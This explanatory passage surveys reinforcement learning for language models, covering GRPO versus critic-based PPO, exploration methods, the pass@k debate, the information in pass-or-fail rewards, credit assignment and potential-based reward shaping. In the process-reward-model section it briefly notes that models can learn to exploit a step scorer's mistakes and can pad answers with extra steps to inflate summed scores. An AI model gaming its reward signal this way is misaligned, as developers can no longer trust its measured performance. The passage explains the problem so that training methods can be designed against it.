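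The answers also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although no part of the reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. After 8,200 steps, the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

Much of this ability probably came from the starting model. Its training text contained a lot of maths and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the starting model could produce plausible solutions and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct one 93% of the time, so GRPO usually has a correct answer to reinforce.

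R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. R1 reached 79.8% on the same competition.

### Training reports from 2026

Developers still used GRPO in 2026, but with changes. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training on maths, science, code and tool use with groups of 32 answers and scores of 0 or 1. To make the model improve faster, the developers dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model. They also chose maths and science problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve. For long tasks such as fixing software, they subtracted the group mean from each score but did not divide by the standard deviation.

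In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek made a larger change by no longer using reinforcement learning to combine specialist models' skills in one model. It used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists gave to each next token. It therefore gets feedback on every token, while the end-of-episode rewards train the specialists.

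Z.ai returned to using a critic for GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the model's tasks were so long that the developers had to split attempts into pieces, which made it hard to compare each attempt with its group's average score. They switched to PPO, which can evaluate each attempt separately.

### The dispute over critics

A critic is usually about as large as the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that removing it frees nearly half the memory used in training. DeepSeek also considered it inherently difficult for a critic to predict the final score from a partial answer, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

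DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. When PPO used λ = 0.95, a common default, it did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it did nearly as well. The length of the answers probably explains much of the gap at λ = 0.95. At the first token of a 1,000-token answer, that setting gives the final score a weight of about 6 × 10⁻²³, so the update depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical because PPO needed more tuning and more memory.

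Other researchers have since argued that critics work well if trained properly. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used one answer per question, so training didn't have to wait for the slowest answer in a group. They trained the critic on much more data beforehand, froze part of the critic, and updated the rest twice for every policy update. Z.ai used this method, SAO, for GLM-5.2.

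The table compares SAO with GRPO on maths problems, using a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so the GRPO column shows a version with SAO's stricter clipping.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
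| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%. But a critic alone wasn't enough, since VAPO, an earlier critic-based method, also collapsed in these tests.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, also matched or beat a group baseline while using one answer per question, on maths problems with models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They kept the critic's predictions within the range of possible scores and trained it on final scores instead of its own later estimates. They also gave it the correct answer, which the policy doesn't receive. This is allowed because the correct answer doesn't depend on which token the model samples. *SAPO* (2026) reduces the resources needed by using a single model as both policy and critic.

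However, a model can learn from one answer per question without a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the average score of a whole batch of different questions as the baseline. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates, and its average accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. A version with a group baseline and the same number of answers finished within half a point of that. The method depended on giving every answer equal weight regardless of length. When they weighted every token equally instead, long wrong answers had too much influence, and the model's answers grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. They didn't compare the method with one that uses a critic.

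*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) found similar average scores for PPO and GRPO on long tasks. PPO was steadier but learned more slowly, because its critic took time to become reliable.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, carried out more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a critic helps. A critic reduces noise, but its errors can push the gradient in the wrong direction. Larger batches average out noise but not these errors. They approximate how well a gradient estimate lines up with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect, as

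c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of episodes in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that an unlimited batch would give. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 16 episodes, the alignment is 0.30 for PPO and 0.13 for GRPO. With 4,096 episodes, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. Their alignments are equal at 1,500 episodes.

A critic helps more in longer episodes because they add noise. For scores between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues proved that the variance of a REINFORCE estimate grows at most linearly with the horizon if each action's contribution is bounded. In a simulated running robot, the noise measure ν for GRPO rose from 144 to 4,032 when they increased the horizon from 5 to 200 decisions.

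Their experiments with language models mostly fit this account. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat it with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts. PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). With 2,048 attempts, the two methods were level, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computing time.

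The models in these experiments had only three or four billion parameters, and the terminal tasks had only one training run per setting. The critics also saw hidden information, such as correct answers or the tests used for grading, which may have made them unusually accurate. Still, batch size could explain part of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues used batches of 128 for long tasks with tools, and Wei and colleagues also found that training with a critic worked better on long tasks at that size. R1-Zero learned from batches of 512 on mostly shorter problems, where a critic would probably have made less difference.

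## How often a reward is found and how much it tells

An agent whose episodes all score zero usually learns nothing from them, with or without a critic. If each episode succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average. On the twenty-stage lock, random play gives p = 1/1,048,576. An agent that presses the right button 90% of the time at each stage has p = 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it opens the lock about once in eight episodes.

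An agent can do far better than random play if it also uses what it sees during the episode. It can see when it has moved to the spoiled track, so it can record which button caused this and press the other one from then on. Each failed episode reveals the correct button for at least one stage, so the agent fails at most 20 times and opens the lock by the 21st episode. On average it needs 11 episodes, because half of its first guesses are right. Even an agent that doesn't know the spoiled track is bad can open the lock by trying both buttons in all 39 states, which takes 22 well-planned episodes.

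This works only because the agent can recognise its state. If the two tracks looked the same, a failure would rule out just one of the 1,048,576 sequences, and an agent that never repeated a sequence would need about 524,000 episodes on average to find the right one. Language models are closer to this case, since they rarely write the same partial solution twice and nothing marks the token where a solution went wrong.

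### Exploration methods and Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because its points are rare. The player searches underground rooms and scores only for things like collecting keys and opening doors. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a rolling skull, and most mistakes are fatal. DQN scored 0 in 2015, while an average human player scores about 4,750.

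One way to encourage exploration is to add a bonus for unfamiliar states, such as β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. Unfamiliar states are then worth reaching even if the real score is always zero. But in a video game almost every image is new, so simple counts say little. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues estimated the counts with a model that gives each image a probability and learns from every frame. If an image has probability ρ before the model learns from it and ρ′ afterwards, its estimated count is

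N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an image appeared once in 100 frames, a model that simply counts gives it a probability of ρ = 1/100, which becomes ρ′ = 2/101 after the image appears once more. The formula then gives a count of exactly 1. A better model also gives a high count to a new image that resembles familiar ones. With this bonus, the agent explored 15 rooms instead of 2.

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI used a simpler measure called random network distillation. One network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar images, so the program uses the prediction error as the bonus.

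But novelty isn't always useful. An agent might keep watching random static on a screen because every frame is different. Novelty bonuses also fade with repeated visits, so an agent may leave a promising area before exploring everything nearby, and then fail to find its way back.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber presented in 2019, deals with this by saving the states it reaches. It picks a saved state, restores the game to that point, and explores from there with random actions. Restoring the game requires the "local access" to a simulator described earlier. The program shrinks each image to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and treats identical small images as the same state. Once it has found a high-scoring sequence of actions, it trains a network to play well even when the game sometimes repeats an input at random.

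For this last step, Go-Explore used a method that Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI had published in 2018. The agent starts near the end of a successful game, and the starting point moves earlier once the agent succeeds often enough from there. On the lock, it would start at stage 20 on the clean track and have only one button to find. It would then start at stage 19, already knowing the last button, and continue back to the first stage. Each stage would take at most two episodes, or 40 in all. But someone has to provide a successful game or another way to start near the goal. Salimans and Chen used one recording of a human player.

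| Player | Year | Score on Montezuma's Revenge | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 | none |
| Estimated visit counts | 2016 | about 3,400 | none |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 | none |
| Starting near the end | 2018 | 74,500 | saved states and one human game |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | about 43,000 | saved states |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 2019 | over 650,000 | saved states, plus the player's position, room and keys |

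The best run of the last version scored nearly 18 million, compared with the human record of 1.2 million. The scores aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the highest ones depended on restoring saved states and on knowledge of the game.

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents by starting them near the end of a successful attempt at each task and moving the start backwards. They then trained the agents on states the agents reached by themselves. An agent with 1.5 billion parameters completed 90.1% of simulated household tasks and 80.2% of online shopping tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. However, the GRPO figures come from earlier work, and the new method also changes how actions get credit, so it isn't clear how much the starting points contributed.

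Failures can also be useful if the agent is learning to reach many different goals. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the program can relabel the episode as a success at pushing the block there. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) cites Hindsight Experience Replay (2017) as a classic example. In its simplest test, the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target pattern. The DQN algorithm could handle patterns of up to 13 bits alone and up to 50 with relabelling. Relabelling is harder to apply to maths, because a wrong answer to one problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth solving.

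### Pretraining as a source of exploration

Developers of language models mostly avoid the exploration problem by starting with a model that already succeeds some of the time. A model that chose its tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, makes sensible continuations much more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore started with an accuracy of 15.6% on the AIME. Sampling from such a model explores different plausible solutions instead of random strings. Developers can raise p further by first training the model on worked examples of similar tasks.

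Prakash and Buvanesh tested what happens when pretraining isn't enough. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The model never succeeded, so a variant of GRPO had no gradient to learn from. Three methods intended for rare rewards also failed. Two credited individual steps, and the third encouraged at least one success among several attempts. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three points, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

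The methods that credit individual steps couldn't help because they score a step by how often attempts succeed after it, and no attempts succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh then used two stronger models to score the steps for one of these methods. The stronger models could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems, and gave a useful signal on roughly half of the steps or more. The model being trained still failed, and often just repeated characters or words.

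The model learned to solve the hard problems, with no change to the algorithm, when half of the training problems were easier ones with five branches of five points. Other easy problems didn't help. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all these types worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which easy problems are useful. But the experiment used one small model and an artificial task, and the model must already be able to solve some of the easier problems.

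### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The result on the star-shaped graphs bears on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with success probability p, the chance of this is

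pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

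Training can raise average pass@1 but lower average pass@256 if it makes success more likely on some problems and less likely on others. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could solve almost every problem the trained models could, and were likely to write the solutions that the trained models wrote. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When the researchers checked the reasoning on the hardest school maths problems by hand, they found that the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly. However, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved a wider range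 of problems than its base model.

ProRL, also from 2025, led to a different conclusion. Its developers trained for longer on a wider variety of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far the policy can move. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* reports a result closer to Yue's. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run, but it had not tested ProRL's training method.

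Several later studies support the view that training mainly improves reliability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. With tight length limits, most of the change in accuracy came from how often models finished their answers within the limit. With looser limits, the trained models did better mainly because they made fewer mistakes on problems that the starting models could already solve.

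Yang then looked for problems that only one of the two models could solve. The gain from newly solved problems, minus the loss of previously solved ones, was at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, just 3.5% remained in that group after more sampling or a closer reading. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly found that a base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, could solve all 29 whose answers short training had corrected, although longer training modestly improved reasoning.

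The improvement from reinforcement learning may also depend on only a few choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined model solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so the combined model kept more of the base model's variety.

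An overall decline in pass@k can still hide gains on some problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems as a seven-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same maths questions. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

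In one experiment, the model was updated only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. Its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model can learn from such problems without a single success if each wrong answer scores −1 and the group's average isn't subtracted, because training then makes every sampled mistake less likely.

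Adding a few worked examples from a stronger model can improve on reinforcement learning alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 20 such examples in each of three rounds of training, choosing problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. They followed the examples with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. *KARL* (2026) reports improvements at every number of attempts without needing a comparison with a stronger model, but on longer agent tasks.

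The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models on single operations in invented algebra systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. If each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of N steps succeeds with probability of about p^N, so raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success rate on five-step chains from 0.24% to 17%. Among the chains the models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The training also made some models worse at single operations they had already mastered.

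A model that succeeds at a task 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so repeated failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. In the lock example, the agent could already press every correct button, but raising its accuracy at each stage from 50% to 90% raises pass@256 from 0.02% to almost 100%.

The evidence mostly suggests that standard training on maths problems makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. Longer training, a wider mix of tasks and a few outside examples seem able to extend what a model can solve, but most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much these methods would help the largest models.

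### Information in a pass-or-fail score

The success rate also determines how much an agent can learn from each score. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A pass-or-fail score carries an average of

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. This quantity, the entropy of the score, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. If an agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds, the score is rarely a surprise and carries little information. The table applies the formula to the lock.

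| Accuracy at each stage | Chance of opening the lock | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.00002 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.009 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.53 |
| 96.6% | 50% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.68 |

The combination contains 20 bits, one for each stage. A random player learns almost nothing from a failure and all 20 bits from the first success. The agent that records which buttons spoil the track sees where it made its first mistake. This gives it about 2 bits per episode, so it needs only about ten episodes. Most of its information comes from the states it visits, and very little comes from the score.

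Toby Ord uses a similar calculation to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), written for Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits, but tokens become easier to predict as the model improves, and Ord estimates that each one provides about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data, using rough estimates for both, and also gets about 3 bits per token.

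In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per episode. An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens at most 0.000001. Ord concludes that this newer kind of training reduces the information available per unit of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The reduction is larger for longer tasks.

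The correctness scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could provide at most one bit each, or less than a megabyte in total. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model would provide about 5.5 terabytes.

Ord warns that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A score for partial success could provide more than one bit, although he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also points out that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website usually isn't.

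This last point can explain why reinforcement learning works so well despite providing so few bits. Pretraining trains a model to predict every word, and most of those predictions have little to do with any particular problem. In reinforcement learning, every score bears directly on the task, and a model that already knows the relevant facts and methods may need only a small change in how it uses them. A model can therefore get much better at maths from a few million bits, though it couldn't learn a language from scratch with so few.

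Ord expects the limited information to affect the range of things models learn more than how well they learn them. Pretraining on text about thousands of subjects often produced abilities that developers hadn't planned for. Reinforcement learning can make models very good at the tasks developers choose, but he expects less improvement on other tasks.

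## Working out which actions earned the reward

An end-of-episode score rates the whole episode, so to learn from it efficiently, an agent has to work out how much each action contributed. This problem is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and cites a setup in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO would give every token in such an episode the same advantage.

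### Credit as a comparison

The credit of an action is the difference it makes to the expected final score. It has a definite value only once someone states the alternative:

credit of a against a′ in state s = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Both action values assume that the agent follows the same policy afterwards. The advantage used in policy gradient methods is a special case where the alternative action is a new sample from the policy.

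An action's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. Checking a correct line of a proof gets no credit compared with leaving the line alone, but a lot compared with changing it to something false. Credit also depends on the policy followed afterward. On the twenty-stage lock, the right first press gets much more credit if the later presses are right than if they are random.

These credits don't have to add up to the score. In an episode that opens the lock, changing any one of the twenty presses would turn the score from 1 to 0, so each press has a credit of 1. Dividing the score between them requires a different rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each press's contribution over every order in which the presses could be added. Here, it gives each press 1/20. Calculating it exactly requires the score for all 1,048,576 subsets of the presses. To avoid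 scoring every subset, SCAR, which applies the Shapley value to reasoning steps, relies on sampling.

### Measuring credit by restoring the state

A trainer who can restore the state that preceded an action can measure the action's credit directly. They take the action in one copy of the state and an alternative in another, let the same policy finish both episodes, and subtract the alternative's score from the action's. Both copies have the same past, so the difference can't come from anything that happened earlier. Zhang shows that the average of many of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the credit, provided both copies start from the same state and use the same scoring.

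The restored state has to include everything that affects the outcome. For an agent that edits files or buys things online, feeding the conversation back into the model doesn't undo the edits or purchases. Even for a maths problem, a model that reprocesses its own text may not return to the exact internal state it had while writing. Zhang recommends running identical copies several times to see how much their scores differ by chance.

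Logs of past episodes can be much less informative. Zhang gives an example in which they don't even show whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose an agent sees the toss of a fair coin, which the log doesn't record. It presses the red button on heads and the blue one on tails, and it always scores 1. At least two environments would produce this log:

- Red always scores 1, and blue scores 1 only on tails. On average, red is worth 1 and blue 1/2, so red's credit against blue is +1/2.
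- Blue always scores 1, and red scores 1 only on heads. Red's credit is then −1/2.

A million more episodes would look the same in both environments, but a trainer who could return to the point before the button press and press the other button would soon learn which environment it was.

Logs are enough to work out which actions earned the reward if two conditions hold. Among episodes with the same recorded state, the agent's choice must not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects the score, and the agent must sometimes take each action. Random presses on the lock meet both conditions if the log includes the stage and the track. Language-model agents choose actions based on text that a log can include, but they rarely produce the same long text twice, so trainers often group situations that are similar but not identical. This can cause the same problem as the hidden coin, because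 details the grouping ignores may have influenced both the action and the score.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

A designer can also give the agent extra rewards during the episode, which is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this safely. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

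F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards over an episode add up to

[ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + [ Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + … + [ Φ(end) − Φ(s_H) ] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₁)

All the potentials between the first and last states cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, shaping lowers every return from a given starting state by the same amount, Φ(s₁). The best policy therefore doesn't change, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the whole ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds with discounting, because the discounted terms cancel in the same way.

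On the lock, the potential could be the number of right presses so far divided by 20, and zero on the spoiled track. Each right press then earns 0.05 immediately. A wrong press at stage 11 earns −0.5, which cancels everything the agent has collected. The last right press also earns 0.05, which is the score of 1 minus the potential of 0.95. The total is still 1 for opening the lock and 0 for failing, but the agent can now learn from its first right press instead of its first complete success.

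A bonus without the deductions can change the best policy. Suppose the lock had a third button that moved the agent back one stage, and the agent could press as many buttons as it liked. If the designer gave 0.05 for every right press and deducted nothing, opening the lock directly would earn 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2. An agent that pressed a right button and went back 41 times would already have 2.05, and it could keep earning more forever. With the potential, each step back deducts 0.05, so a full loop adds nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that only the total cancels, and single moves in a loop can still earn a positive reward.

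Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, for any bonus that doesn't come from a potential, there is some environment where none of the policies that are best with the bonus are best without it. Such a bonus can still be harmless in other environments. For example, on the ordinary lock, which has no way back, adding a bonus of 0.05 for each right press leaves the best policy unchanged.

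Designers often have advice that doesn't fit the formula, such as "prefer this button". *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. Other researchers later showed that the conversion could still change the best policy, and proposed reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training.

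The theorem doesn't determine which potential to use. The ideal choice is V⋆, the value under the best policy. In an environment without randomness, the best action then has a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look at the next reward. But V⋆ is what the agent is trying to learn, so in practice the potential is a guess at it. A bad guess can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

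### One reward at the end or one for each step

Suppose an environment gives a reward at every step. An agent could see each of these rewards, or only their total when the episode ends. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared how many episodes the agent needs in each case. (For the plain lock there is nothing to compare, since every reward before the last is zero.)

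Their main result depends on coverability, or how widely different policies can spread. For each stage, imagine choosing one fixed mix μ of states and actions to sample from. The coverability C is

C = the minimum over mixes μ of the maximum over policies π, stages, states s and actions a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at that stage. If C is small, one mix represents every policy reasonably well. On the lock, each stage after the first has four combinations of track and button, and for each of them some policy reaches it every time. The best mix therefore gives each combination a probability of 1/4, and C is 4. If the state is the full list of presses, stage 20 has 1,048,576 combinations and C is 1,048,576.

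Chen and colleagues proved that when C is bounded, seeing only the total costs little. For a formula with d adjustable weights, their algorithm gets within ε of the best policy in roughly

C · d · H³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithms. This is only about H times the bound for a standard algorithm that sees every reward. It assumes that the agent's formulas can represent the true rewards and values, and also the results of Bellman backups.

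The algorithm estimates the hidden reward of each step and the values at the same time. The estimated rewards have to add up to the observed totals, and the values have to satisfy the Bellman equation for those rewards. Among the estimates that fit well, it selects an optimistic one and runs the corresponding policy. Estimating the rewards first and then exploring with them can fail completely, because the agent may keep collecting episodes that never correct the errors in its estimates.

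The calculation is too demanding for large problems, but a simpler version works in deterministic environments. Without randomness, the reward for a step equals Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s′), so the agent can look for a value function that makes these differences add up to the total reward observed for the episode.

Without bounded coverability, the gap can be exponential. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the agent knows the transition rule and the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. An agent that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, while one that sees only their sum needs exponentially many in d even to come within 0.1. Seeing only the sum turns the task into a known hard problem, in which the score barely changes until an action points close to a hidden direction in d dimensions. This is consistent with the positive result because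 the problem's coverability is exponentially large.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies agents that learn only from logged episodes. When each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the log contains only totals, the number of episodes needed grows as H⁴/ε², where H is the episode length and ε is the allowed error. The known lower bound when the log contains every reward is H³/ε². The extra factor of H appears even in a chain with one state per stage, two actions and no randomness, so it comes from adding up the rewards, not from exploration.

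This applies only when the final score is a sum. If the score is 1 only when every stage succeeds, which is how the lock works, Ren and Xie proved that the number of logged episodes can grow as 2^H. Their lower bound on the average loss from n episodes is

¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

With 20 stages, getting the loss below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 episodes, even if each button the best policy would press appears in the log at least half as often as that policy would press it.

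On a lock whose two tracks look the same, the difference comes from how the presses are scored. If the score were the share of right presses, random episodes that began with the right button would average 0.05 more than the others, whether or not the later presses were right. A few hundred random episodes would be enough to find all twenty buttons. With the all-or-nothing score, nearly every random episode scores 0, so comparing averages gives almost no information about which buttons are right.

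### Branching from intermediate points

For language models, the most direct way to estimate credit is to restart from a half-finished answer. VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this instead of using PPO's critic. It samples several continuations from an intermediate point and uses their average score as the value of that point. If 2 of 8 continuations started just before a reasoning step succeed, and 6 of 8 started just after it succeed, the step's estimated credit is 0.5. This is the estimated gain in the chance of success over what the model would usually have written there.

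Eight continuations give a rough estimate. If the true success rates are 25% and 75%, the estimated credit has a typical error of 0.22. Sampling eight continuations from every token of a 10,000-token answer would also mean generating 80,000 extra answers, so some methods branch only between reasoning steps.

### Learned step scorers

A trainer can generate these samples once and train a network, called a process reward model, to predict the results. Math-Shepherd, from 2024, labels a step as correct if enough of the continuations sampled after it reach the right answer. A network trained on these labels can score new steps without sampling continuations. Zhang counts process reward models as a form of credit assignment, but warns that their scores are only predictions unless someone checks them against real continuations.

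How a trainer combines the step scores also matters. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Their sum is 2.8, and adding an unnecessary but safe fifth step that scores 0.9 would raise it to 3.7. PURE, a method from 2025, instead values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps. Measured from the first step, that value is 0.1 no matter how many safe steps the model adds.

The shaping theorem suggests another approach. If the scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, a trainer can use that estimate as a potential and give extra reward only for changes in it. These extra rewards cancel over the episode, so even a mistaken scorer leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding the raw scores can change the best policy, and models can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

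### Mixing credit for episodes and steps

Comparing several attempts at the same task can also assign credit to individual steps, without extra samples or another network. GiGPO, which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds steps where different attempts received the same observation, such as the same view of a room. It compares how well the attempts did from there and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole episode.

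The step comparison is more specific, but it relies on small groups whose members may have different histories. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how to balance the two comparisons. Its method, GACA, gives more weight to the step comparison when the model assigned an unusually low probability to its own response. This assumes that an uncertain model is more likely to be choosing between actions with different consequences.

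The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Episode credit alone led to a success rate of 85.9%, and step credit alone to 84.6%. The best fixed mixture, half of each, reached 93.1%, and GACA reached 96.9%. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each episode lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got the larger weights.

These figures average three evaluations of the same trained model, not three training runs, and the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best in evaluation. The benefit of mixing seems reliable, since every mixture they tested beat either kind of credit alone, but the advantage of GACA over a fixed mixture is less certain.

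### Hindsight credit

Hindsight credit uses the outcome to reassess the actions. It asks how much more common an action is among successful episodes than among all episodes from the same state. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

If an action raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%, it is twice as common in successful episodes as in all episodes.

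Using a ratio assigns credit very differently from using subtraction. When an agent presses the lock's buttons at random, each right press doubles its chance of success, so every right press gets the same ratio. The chance starts at 1/1,048,576 and reaches 1 after the last press. By subtraction, the first right press adds less than a millionth to the chance of success, and the last adds a half.

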